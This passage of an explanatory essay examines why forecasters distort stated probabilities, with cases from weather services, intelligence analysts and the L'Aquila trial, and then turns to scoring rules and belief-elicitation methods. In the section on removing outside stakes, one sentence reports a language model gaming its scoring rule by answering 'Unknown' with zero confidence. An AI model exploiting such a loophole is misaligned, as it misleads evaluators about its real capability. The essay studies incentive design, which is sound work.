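
and setting the derivative to zero gives

(*r* / (1 − *r*))² = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If the penalty is the cube of the error, the odds of the best report are the square root of the odds of the belief. A belief of 90% has odds of 9, so the best report has odds of 3, or 75%. More generally, if the penalty is the error raised to the power *k*, the odds of the best report are the odds of the belief raised to the power 1/(*k* − 1). Any *k* above 2 moves the best report toward 50%.

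| Belief | Best report if a miss counts four times as much | Best report if a false alarm counts four times as much | Best report under the cubed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 63% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | 75% |

A forecaster might inflate a low probability because they fear missing an event or because they fear any confident error. To tell which, we need to look at the same forecaster's high probabilities. Fear of a miss raises them, while fear of any confident error lowers them.

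### Rain forecasts and the complaining public

The Weather Channel is the best-known example of one-sided blame. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't mind an unexpectedly nice day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that it would "probably be in trouble" if its forecasts had no bias toward rain.

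Bickel and Kim suspected that the channel's editing software caused the bias, and Rose was also the meteorologist who explained the channel's procedures to them. The two explanations could both be true, since a company may be slow to fix a software fault that spares it complaints. Rose's remark shows that the channel saw an advantage in the bias, but it isn't evidence that forecasters raised their numbers on purpose.

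In Bickel and Kim's data, same-day forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 percentage points from April to September, but by only 2.9 points in the other months. Fear of blame could explain the difference, because people make more outdoor plans in summer. The software could also explain it, if forecasters chose descriptions such as "isolated thunder" more often in summer.

The channel's staff rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet those for eight days ahead were 5.2 points too high on average, as were the same-day forecasts. Those for seven days ahead were 1.5 points too low. An overall bias toward rain can therefore arise without a forecaster adjusting the number for fear of complaints.

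A larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), compared the channel with the US government's National Weather Service and with CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to businesses. It used almost 13 million forecasts collected for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The table shows the average forecast minus the frequency of rain, in percentage points.

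| Forecast | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead, October–March | −1.7 | +3.2 | −3.0 |
| One day ahead, April–September | −3.0 | +0.6 | −6.4 |
| Three days ahead, October–March | −5.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Three days ahead, April–September | −6.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |

By this time, The Weather Channel's bias toward rain was small in its one-day forecasts and had reversed in its three-day forecasts. CustomWeather's forecast chances of rain were too low on average at every range in both seasons. The table doesn't support a general rule that commercial forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain.

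The Weather Service's figures overstate its bias toward low forecasts. It doesn't display a 0% chance of rain, and usually doesn't display 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted every missing forecast as 0%, though some were really 10%. But this can't explain all of the bias, because one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would also have been better calibrated if they had been about five points higher.

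The popular version of the story is simpler. According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), Eric Floehr told Silver that The Weather Channel and AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain, while the Weather Service's forecasts were closer to what happened. ForecastWatch calls the commercial bias deliberate exaggeration. Floehr also co-wrote the 2011 study, whose results give that account less support.

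The Weather Service's forecasts were more informative than The Weather Channel's. One day ahead in the colder months, its squared error was 47% lower than that of a constant forecast equal to the average frequency of rain, while The Weather Channel's was 42% lower. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), a smaller comparison of about a year of Weather Service and media forecasts for Oklahoma City, found no clear best forecaster.

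### Cautious numbers from intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts can get into trouble for missing a war or for predicting one that never comes. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government intelligence unit. The analysts chose from nine probabilities between 0 and 1, and experts from outside the division then determined whether each event had happened.

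The forecasts were very good. 94% were right, if we count anything above 50% as a prediction that the event would happen. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency. But the analysts were underconfident, meaning that their probabilities tended to be too close to 50%.

To correct this, Mandel and Barnes raised the odds of every forecast to the power of 2.2, which they chose because it gave the best calibration. This turns 75% into about 92%. The typical gap between stated probabilities and frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version that used only the unit's existing scale, replacing 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%, worked almost as well.

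If the analysts' beliefs were calibrated and their underconfidence came from hedging to avoid large errors, the correction's power of 2.2 corresponds to a penalty that grows with the error to the power of 3.2. A constant weight ratio couldn't explain the underconfidence, because the analysts' low probabilities were too high and their high probabilities too low.

Mandel and Barnes suggest accountability as a cause. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers. The political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock were overconfident, and they knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously. But the two groups answered different questions in different settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accountability.

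In the Canadian data, median underconfidence was 7.1 percentage points on questions that mattered more to policymakers and 4.4 on less important ones. Analysts were about equally good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't on both kinds of question, so their ability doesn't explain the difference. Importance still predicted underconfidence after the researchers allowed for difficulty, but the two together explained only about an eighth of the variation.

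Analysts may also have believed the numbers they wrote. Intelligence organizations seldom track the accuracy of their forecasts, and people who never learn how often they are right could easily underestimate their own skill. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so policymakers couldn't have blamed an analyst for a particular percentage, although managers did review them.

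Mandel and Barnes found few forecasts between 40% and 60%, and argue that analysts who cared only about playing safe would have made many. This rules out the crudest hedging, in which every difficult question gets a 50% answer, but not proportional hedging, in which analysts move each forecast part of the way toward 50%. Under a penalty with a power of 3.2, an analyst reports between 40% and 60% only if her belief is between about 29% and 71%, and analysts this good at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't would seldom be so unsure.

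Even when a unit correctly diagnoses its underconfidence, adjusting its forecasts can cause harm if it doesn't tell its readers. Policymakers who have learned that the unit's "75%" usually means about 90% will adjust a corrected 90% upward too. Mandel and Barnes also advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the formula.

### L'Aquila before and after the earthquake

The L'Aquila trial, which Lerch and colleagues cited as an example of forecasters facing one-sided blame, punished a failure to warn. But in the days before the earthquake, the pressure was against warning. In *At Fault?*, Hall (2011) describes months of small tremors that had unnerved the city. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was making unofficial predictions from radon gas measurements. According to Giuliani, civil protection officials cited him on 30 March 2009 for causing public alarm and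 forbade him to make further public statements.

The next day, the government's risk commission met in L'Aquila. Hall cites research on three other earthquake-prone parts of Italy, where a medium-sized shock during such a series of tremors was followed within days by a major earthquake about 2% of the time. Evacuating after every such shock would have been a false alarm about 98% of the time. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a repeat of the city's 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but that "the possibility cannot be totally excluded".

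Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, gave the public a different message. He said in a television interview that the situation was "certainly normal" and posed "no danger", and that scientists had assured him the tremors were favourable because they released energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed. He recorded the interview before the meeting, but it aired afterwards. Two of the commission's scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy.

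Saying "no danger" put the probability at practically zero for an event with perhaps a 2% chance. An official who expected trouble only for causing alarm would have a reason to say this. But De Bernardinis's lawyer maintained that his client was repeating what scientists had told him, in which case he may have believed it. We can't tell which from his statement alone. Boschi later said that the meeting was meant to calm the population, and that the scientists didn't understand this until afterwards. This is better evidence of pressure to reassure, although it comes from a man who was facing trial.

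The earthquake struck on 6 April. Prosecutors argued that the commission had assessed the risk badly and given the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information". They didn't accuse the seven men of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison.

Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that an appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The court cleared him over 16 of the 29 deaths but upheld his conviction over the other 13. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the judges found that only his words had a proven link to victims' actions.

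Italy's highest court rejected all the appeals against the scientists' acquittals in November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court* from INGV, the country's geophysics institute. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). In a later civil case, judges denied compensation to the families of seven students who died, attributing the deaths to the students' own decisions rather than to the commission's reassurances (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake*).

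The final criminal judgment therefore gave scientists little reason to inflate a 2% chance. The courts punished the man who had told the public there was no danger and acquitted Boschi, who had called a major earthquake unlikely but possible. However, scientists worked under the original convictions for two years, and the prospect of a long trial can deter even someone who expects an acquittal.

Officials thought they were already seeing the effect in early 2013. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes Francesca Maffini, a civil protection spokesperson, as saying of scientists, "If the risk is between zero and 40%, today they'll tell us it's 40". She said they did this even if they thought the risk was closer to zero, and she blamed the trial itself more than the verdict. If a scientist's single best estimate was 2%, reporting 40% would imply a weight ratio of about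 33.

Maffini's description is an outside impression, since she didn't compare the scientists' private estimates with their reports. The BBC's example is from January 2013, when local authorities in the Garfagnana region of Tuscany advised thousands of residents to sleep in cars or shelters and no earthquake came. A single false alarm is consistent with the scientists having honestly reported a low probability. Stefano Gresta, then president of the geophysics institute, thought the warning had also gone wrong as it passed between levels of government.

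Other experts reacted by saying less. Boschi told Hall that he used to answer journalists' questions but scientists now "have to shut up". According to a statement titled *about the L'Aquila trial*, the commission's new president and many of its members resigned immediately after the 2012 verdict. If the most worried experts stay silent, the public hears a distorted sample of expert opinion even when everyone who speaks is honest.

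The kind of error that draws blame can also change after each failure. Mandel and Barnes use Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's phrase "accountability ping-pong" for how intelligence agencies shift their tolerance for misses and false alarms after the latest mistake. Italian officials silenced a man for raising an alarm, and within four years they were complaining of alarmism. A record that spans such a change mixes two opposite biases, so it could look well calibrated on average even though few individual forecasts were honest.

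### Defensive actions and defensive probabilities

Doctors also have more to fear from missing a disease than from ordering an unnecessary test. Most research on defensive medicine measures their actions, such as how many extra scans and referrals they order. But a doctor can order a defensive test and still state an honest probability.

Suppose a test costs the equivalent of $500, including discomfort, and missing a disease costs the patient the equivalent of $20,000. Testing is worthwhile for the patient if the chance of disease is above 500/20,000, or 2.5%. A doctor who puts the chance at 2% would not order the test. If a miss would also cost the doctor $30,000, her own threshold falls to 500/50,000, or 1%, so she orders it. She still believes the chance is 2%, and she can tell the patient so.

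The probability itself becomes defensive if she tells the patient the chance is 5%, perhaps to justify the test or to protect herself if he refuses it. Researchers can't distinguish the two situations by counting tests. They would need to record the probabilities that doctors state for similar patients under different liability rules. Even then, the stated probabilities might differ because liability made doctors examine patients more carefully, which changed their beliefs.

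Patients' outcomes are also a poor check on doctors' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes point out that doctors may be overconfident, but a patient who recovers is unlikely to question the forecast. If a doctor warns of a serious complication and then prevents it, the warning may have been accurate even though the complication never happened. Mandel and Barnes think the same problem applies to lawyers, whose clients care more about the result of a case than the accuracy of the prediction.

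For lawyers, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A lawyer competing for a client may gain from giving a high chance of winning, while one who expects a complaint after a defeat is safer giving a low one. An overconfident estimate may therefore be as much a response to incentives as a cautious one.

### Do severe outcomes change the report or the belief?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can hold an event's probability constant and change only how bad the event is. If people give higher numbers for worse events, they may be guarding against the more serious mistake. They may also believe that worse events are more likely, perhaps because frightening outcomes come to mind more easily.

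In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, Weber (1994) reviews earlier research and argues that the probabilities people give depend partly on which mistake would be worse. One of her main examples is an experiment she published with Denis Hilton in 1990, in which people translated phrases such as "slight chance" into numbers. Most gave a higher number for a slight chance of a stomach upset than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach upsets are more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either gave a higher number for skin cancer.

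Weber's explanation is that someone who underestimates the risk of cancer could die for lack of monitoring, whereas someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved. But the participants were interpreting someone else's words, and they may have been making a reasonable guess about what the speaker meant. If doctors use "slight chance" of cancer only for risks large enough to mention, the phrase means something different in that context.

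An experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner, which Weber also describes, changed people's costs more directly. Participants saw several estimates of a used car's value and judged its "true" value as an agent for either the buyer or the seller. Buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates, and sellers' agents to the high ones.

Weber illustrates their model with two estimates for an old Volvo, $2,300 from a mechanic and $1,800 from an uncle. If the mechanic's estimate gets a weight of 0.7 because he has more expertise, the weighted average is $2,150. The model then moves the judgement by a fraction of the $500 gap between the estimates, down for a buyer and up for a seller. With a fraction of one quarter, the buyer's agent says $2,025 and the seller's agent says $2,275. The agents have the same information but face different costs, so their answers differ because of their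 roles.

The theory makes a testable prediction about probabilities. Weber notes that an event's severity should have no effect on the estimate when overestimates and underestimates have equally bad consequences, and should lower it when overestimates have worse consequences. If severe events simply seemed more likely, severity would still raise the estimate in both cases.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested this by varying whether the event could be controlled. Participants saw an objective representation of the probability, so they didn't have to interpret a vague phrase. They judged a controllable event more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was more neutral, but the effect disappeared when the event was uncontrollable. This supports the asymmetric-loss account, because underestimating a danger is especially harmful when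 a higher estimate could have led someone to prevent it. A general tendency to see bad events as more likely should have affected both kinds of event.

The result still doesn't show that participants privately believed a lower number than they gave. Weber suggests that people start from an initial estimate and then imagine other possible values, and that fear of underestimating leads them to imagine more values above the estimate than below it. If so, a difference in how bad the two errors are changes the belief itself, and the person reports it sincerely. The experiments are better evidence of what causes the shift than of whether it happens before or after someone forms a belief.

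This limits what they imply about professionals. A seismologist who inflates a risk after L'Aquila may do so knowingly, or she may now find the higher number more convincing. Protecting her from prosecution might end deliberate exaggeration immediately, but a changed belief could persist after the threat was gone.

### Looking well informed

Wanting to seem knowledgeable can lead forecasters to distort their forecasts even when the public treats misses and false alarms alike. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel, for example, deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it thought viewers would read it as an admission of ignorance. Of the 16,815 eight-day-ahead forecasts that Bickel and Kim studied, 4,082 gave a 60% chance and only 95 gave 50%. Yet it rained about 21% of the time, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was much more likely than usual.

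The same concern can lead forecasters to leave out a probability. Curry's extracts from Silver describe the April 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Weather Service predicted that the river would peak at 49 feet, and the city's levees could withstand 52. Based on past errors, there was about a 35% chance that the river would overflow the levees, but the service publicized only the 49-foot figure. The river reached 54 feet. The forecasters later told researchers that they had feared the public would lose confidence if they expressed any uncertainty.

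Economists have studied how this motive can make forecasters herd, meaning that they stay close to what everyone already expects. Suppose the public gives an event an 80% chance, and a forecaster receives private evidence for or against it. Her evidence is correct 90% of the time if she is skilled and 50% of the time if she is unskilled. Both are equally likely, and nobody, including the forecaster, knows which she is, so her evidence is correct 70% of the time overall.

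By Bayes' rule, her belief in the event falls from 80% to 63% if her evidence points against it and rises to 90% if her evidence points toward it. An audience that expects honesty will infer her evidence from her report and check it against the outcome. The audience then raises its probability that she is skilled from 50% to 64% if the evidence proves right, or lowers it to 17% if the evidence proves wrong.

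When she believes the event is 63% likely, reporting 63% gives her an expected reputation of 34%, while reporting 90% gives her 47%. The higher report does better because the event is still more likely to happen than not, so she will more often appear to have had the right evidence. She therefore reports 90% whatever her evidence is. The event happens only 80% of the time, so her reports are too high, and the public can't infer her evidence from them.

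Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse this problem in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). If the market expects honest reports, forecasters shift their reports toward the public expectation. Once the market understands this incentive, it stops taking precise forecasts at face value, and forecasters can convey only rough information. The forecasts are then vague but no longer biased toward the public expectation.

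They also show that a contest in which only the best forecaster wins has the opposite effect. Suppose ten forecasters all give an event a 70% chance. The one with the lowest Brier penalty on that event wins a prize, and tied forecasters split it. If all ten say 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize. A forecaster who instead says 71% wins the whole prize if the event happens, so her expected share rises to 70%.

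The others have the same incentive, so their reports also move to the extremes. The forecasters stop changing their reports when seven say 100% and three say 0%, because no one can then gain by switching. The seven share the prize if the event happens and the three share it if it doesn't, so everyone again expects one tenth of it. The average report is still 70%, but none of the ten has stated her belief. The Brier score no longer rewards honesty because the prize depends on rank instead of on the score itself.

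Silver cites Tetlock's finding that events political experts called absolutely certain failed to happen 25% of the time. The experts' certainty was more likely sincere than exaggerated to attract attention, because they knew their answers would be anonymous and so could not win them a public reputation. However, a career of being rewarded for bold predictions could have helped to produce that certainty.

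## Recovering beliefs from people who have something at stake

Under a proper scoring rule, people who value every dollar equally do best by reporting their true beliefs, but few people value money this way. Researchers who control the payments can correct for this in several ways, but those who have only past forecasts have fewer options.

### Why risk aversion moves a report toward 50%

Suppose a researcher pays a person $1 minus the Brier penalty. If she reports probability *r*, she receives *A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *B* = 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. If her belief is 0.80 and she reports it, she gets 96 cents or 36 cents. A lower report narrows that gap, which appeals to someone who dislikes risk.

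With belief *p* and utility *u*, she maximizes *p* *u*(*A*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*B*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p* *u*′(*A*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*) *u*′(*B*) *r*,

and therefore

*r* / (1 − *r*) = (*u*′(*A*) / *u*′(*B*)) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The weight ratio is now the marginal utility of one payoff divided by that of the other. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) derives the same relation for a broad class of proper scoring rules. It proves that with two outcomes, a risk-averse person's report lies between her belief and 50%, and moves closer to 50% as she becomes more risk-averse.

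With logarithmic utility and no other wealth, a reporter who believes the probability is 0.80 reports about 0.70. That report pays her 91 cents if the event happens and 52 cents if it doesn't, so an extra dollar is worth 0.57 times as much to her if it happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds of her belief, 4, by 0.57 gives 2.28, the odds of 0.70. This adjustment lowers her expected payment by only about one cent.

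| Belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

Having other wealth weakens the effect. If she has $10 and takes it into account, she reports 0.79. If the researcher then raises the maximum payment from $1 to $10, hoping for more careful answers, she reports 0.75. So small payments should cause little distortion, but Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that people in experiments are noticeably risk-averse even about small gambles.

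With three or more outcomes, the ratio between any two probabilities shrinks in the report, but the probabilities don't all have to move toward equality. In one example, a forecaster with beliefs of 30%, 5% and 65% reports about 35% for the first outcome, which is past one third. A firm relying on such reports could choose a project when the forecaster is pessimistic about it and turn it down when she is more optimistic.

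The evidence is mixed on whether people report truthfully when paid by the quadratic rule (the Brier score used as a payment). *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) found that people tended to do so. A later experiment by Offerman and colleagues gave 93 people events with known probabilities. According to *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley), 15.3% of the reports were exactly one half, more than three times as many as there should have been. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain that cluster, because it moves reports toward one half but not all the way.

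### When the report works as insurance

The calculation so far assumes that the person's other wealth is the same whether or not the event happens. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler dropped this assumption in a 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had suggested keeping payments small enough that a person's utility is nearly a straight line over them. Kadane and Winkler showed that her other wealth must also be independent of the event.

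A farmer with logarithmic utility will have $50,000 after a drought and $100,000 otherwise. She believes the chance of drought is 20%. A researcher offers her a Brier payment of at most a few dollars for her forecast, so the payment itself involves almost no risk. But unlike the fixed loss in the earlier flood example, her loss makes a dollar worth twice as much to her after a drought. She therefore doubles the odds from 0.25 to 0.5 and reports 33%, which gets her slightly more money if there is a drought and slightly less if there isn't. The 33% is her personal risk-neutral probability: she would start to buy drought insurance at a price of about 33 cents per dollar of coverage.

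Beliefs are even harder to recover from people who can also bet on the event. In the earlier market, optimists with a belief of 80% bought contracts at 62 cents until their weighted odds matched the price. If a researcher offered one of those traders a small payment based on the Brier score, she would do best to report 62%. So would every other risk-averse trader who has bet as much as she wants at that price, including the pessimists. Each has already acted on her disagreement with the price by trading, so the researcher learns only the price, which he could have looked up.

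In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and an experiment to study larger payments, outside stakes and hedging opportunities together. They characterized the biases for all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse people, and found "complex distortions of reported beliefs".

### Measuring the distortion and undoing it

A researcher who knows a person's utility function can correct for it by paying the amount of money whose utility equals the score, a remedy Liu and Saona (2026) describe in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. For the person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth, that amount is *e* raised to the power of the score. An honest report of 0.80 then earns her $2.61 if the event happens and $1.43 if it doesn't. The logarithms of those amounts are 0.96 and 0.36, the original Brier payments, so an honest report again maximizes her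 expected utility.

Researchers rarely know anyone's utility function, so Offerman and colleagues (2009) measured the distortion directly. In their method, the researcher first asks for reports on events with known probabilities, such as rolls of dice, under the same payment rule. These answers form a curve that shows how the person's reports vary with the true probability. The researcher then asks about the event of interest and uses the curve in reverse to infer the person's belief. If someone reports 0.70 whenever the known chance is 0.80, the researcher infers a belief of 0.80 from a report of 0.70 about an election.

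This method requires many extra questions for each person. It also assumes that people distort their reports about elections the same way they distort their reports about dice, which is doubtful if they have a stake in the election. And it fails wherever several beliefs lead to the same report, which the cluster of reports at one half suggests does happen.

Such a cluster can arise when people count the worse of the two payments double. For someone who does this and reports above 0.5, the worse payment comes if the event doesn't happen, so she halves the odds of her belief. She reports a belief of 0.80 as 0.67. If her belief is 0.60, halving the odds would put her report below 0.5, where the worse payment comes if the event happens, and she would want to raise it again. She therefore reports 0.5, as does everyone like her with a belief between one third and two thirds.

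Amit Kothiyal, Vitalie Spinu and Peter Wakker proposed adding a fixed sum to one of the two payments. If the person above gets an extra $1 when the event happens, she gets less when it doesn't happen, whatever she reports. She therefore reports half her actual odds at every belief, and the researcher can double the reported odds to recover her belief. The fixed sum doesn't depend on the report, so the rule remains proper for a risk-neutral person.

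### Paying in lottery tickets

Liu and Saona cite a 2011 result by Nicolas Lambert on what a researcher can learn without knowing anything about a person's attitude to risk. If the researcher pays an amount of money determined by the report and the outcome, the payments can generally reveal only whether the person thinks an event is more likely than not. To elicit an exact probability, the researcher has to pay in chances of winning a prize.

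Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turn any such score into a lottery. For a Brier score, the researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the squared error is smaller. The chance of winning is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. These are the payments from before, but in probability instead of dollars. Only two amounts of money are now possible, so expected utility is

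*u*(no prize) + (chance of winning) × (*u*(prize) − *u*(no prize)).

Risk aversion changes the last bracket but not which report gives the best chance of winning, and that is still the belief.

In Edi Karni's 2009 method, the person reports a probability *r*, and the researcher draws a random number *x* between 0 and 1. If *x* is below *r*, she gets a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. Otherwise, she gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability *x*. Suppose she believes 0.80 but reports 0.90. If *x* falls between the two, she gets a bet she thinks has an 80% chance of winning, when reporting 0.80 would have given her a ticket with a better chance. Under-reporting can likewise leave her with a ticket when she thinks the bet has a better chance. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) compares this "declarative" version with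 a "clock" version, in which the ticket's chance of winning rises until the person prefers the ticket to the bet.

Some evidence suggests that lotteries work as intended. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found that people paid by lottery behaved as if their utility were linear. Hossain and Okui's rule performed better than the quadratic rule paid in money in their own experiments, and *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) obtained the same results when different people faced each rule.

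But lottery tickets don't correct for an outside stake. The farmer's $8 prize would still be worth nearly twice as much to her after a drought, so her best report would still be about 33%. Tsakas stresses that the lottery method assumes the prize has the same value in both outcomes.

### Explaining the incentives made reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to Hossain and Okui's rule as the theory predicts. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance, such as 8 in 10, that a red urn would be selected rather than a blue one. Before seeing any other evidence, the students reported the chance of red for a possible $8 prize. Because the researchers had supplied the probability, they knew what an honest report was.

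All the groups were told that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They differed in how much else they learned about the payment. The table covers urns with a stated chance other than 50%.

| What participants learned | Reports that were wrong | Reports that moved toward 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for each report | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 39.8% | 16.9% |
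| A verbal description of the procedure | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing more | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Another group began with no details, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Across all urns, their rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The payments show why someone might be tempted to report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe. Someone who believes there is an 80% chance that the urn is red, and reports 80%, wins the prize 96% of the time if it is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. If they report 70% instead, they win 91% of the time if it is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. The lower report reduces their average winnings by 8 cents, but makes their chance of winning depend much less on the urn's color. One student wrote that a 50–50 answer gave a 75% chance of the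 prize regardless of the urn.

Measured risk aversion didn't predict who would misreport, which is what we would expect if the lottery removes the effect of risk aversion. The calculator helped, so poor arithmetic explains part of the misreporting. To check whether the wording of the question was responsible for the rest, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without asking for a probability. Most people failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one.

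They also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, using the lottery-based rule to ask people how likely they thought they were to come first. When participants weren't told the details of the incentives, men rated their chance about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When they were told, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. However, the samples had only 74 and 68 people, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

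People reported most accurately when they did not know the incentives, but Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable recommending this approach. It works only if people trust the researcher's assurance that honest reporting is in their interest, and the students they tested had no outside reason to misreport. Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions with starker payments, such as which outcome is most likely, with a prize for being right. Such questions don't recover the exact probability, and neither does the kind of money payment that Liu and Saona find to be proper at every level of risk aversion in their model.

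Liu and Saona also found a conflict between rewarding precision and rewarding research. If payments must stay between fixed limits, one of the best rules for persuading someone to investigate pays the same for every report above the initial probability, and the same for every report below it. Someone who starts at 50% then has a strong reason to find out whether the evidence raises or lowers that probability, but no reason to distinguish 60% from 90%.

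### Removing the outside stake

Experimenters often create an outside stake by paying participants both for a decision and for predicting its result. Suppose a player's choice in a game earns her $3 if her partner cooperates and $1 if he doesn't, and she also receives up to $1, under the Brier score, for predicting whether he cooperates. She has logarithmic utility and no other wealth, and she believes he will cooperate with probability 0.80.

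| How the researcher pays | Best report |
|---|---|
| For the game and the prediction | 0.63 |
| For one of them, picked at random | 0.70 |
| For one picked at random, with the prediction paid in lottery tickets | 0.80 |

Random selection works because her prediction counts only when the game pays her nothing, so she can't use it to insure herself against a bad result in the game. Her risk aversion about the Brier payment can still distort her prediction, and the lottery tickets remove that distortion.

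In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2010), Mariana Blanco and colleagues tested whether people hedge by comparing a design that pays for both the game and the belief report with one that prevents hedging. They concluded that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. Many people hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong. Pęski and Stewart note in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) that hedging can distort the choice in the game as well as the reported belief.

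Pęski and Stewart study a case in which random selection isn't enough, because the question concerns the person's own answer. Suppose someone thinks the four options in a multiple-choice question have a 40%, 35%, 25% and 0% chance of being correct. If she picks the best option and honestly reports 40% confidence, her expected Brier payment is $0.76. If she picks the impossible option and reports 0%, she gets $1 for certain. Tan and colleagues' language model used a similar loophole by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

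A version of Karni's method removes the incentive to choose a less likely answer. Someone who honestly reports confidence *p* in her answer wins with probability (1 + *p*²)/2. This is 58% if she chooses the best option and 50% if she chooses the impossible one, so choosing the likeliest answer helps her in both tasks. But Pęski and Stewart prove that for some questions, including how likely someone is to score above a fixed mark on a test, no payment rule can do this.

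Outside the laboratory, researchers may be able to cancel a stake if they know its size. If the farmer had insurance that paid $50,000 after a drought, a dollar would be worth the same to her with or without a drought, and she would report 20%. Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni proposed a way to measure such hidden payments before eliciting the belief. Tsakas objects that the method requires a lot of data and can't handle non-monetary stakes, such as a wife's concern for her paralyzed husband.

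His own 2021 method uses one extra choice to find whether someone's reported probability is above or below what they believe. Suppose a Democrat has reported the chance that her party will win an election, for a prize paid in lottery tickets. The researcher then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second gives her one or the other. The donation makes a Democratic win slightly more likely, so she should prefer the first toss only if the prize is worth more to her when Democrats win, which would also have made her report too high. If she chooses the second toss, her report was too low, and if she is indifferent, it matched her belief.

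The later method, which uses a proxy, recovers the belief itself. In Tsakas's example, the husband enters a trial that gives him either a promising drug or a placebo, with a 50% chance of each. His wife doesn't know which he received. The researcher asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralyzed. She answers each question through bets that count only if that outcome occurs. A dollar may be worth more to her if he recovers, but within either outcome it is worth the same whichever treatment he had.

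Suppose she answers 57.1% and 33.3%. If *R* is her overall probability of recovery, the two answers must average out to the known 50% chance of the drug:

0.571*R* + 0.333(1 − *R*) = 0.50, which gives *R* = 0.70.

She thinks he got the placebo in 42.9% of the cases where he recovers, so her probability of recovery with the placebo is 0.429 × 0.70/0.50 = 0.60, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the drug.

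Small errors in her answers can greatly change the calculated belief. If she had said 59.1% instead of 57.1%, it would have been 0.53. Tsakas compares choosing a proxy to choosing an instrumental variable in statistics, where one assumption replaces another that is harder to defend. That fits Baccelli's argument in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017) that no complete solution can rely on choices alone.

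### Estimating a forecaster's costs from old forecasts

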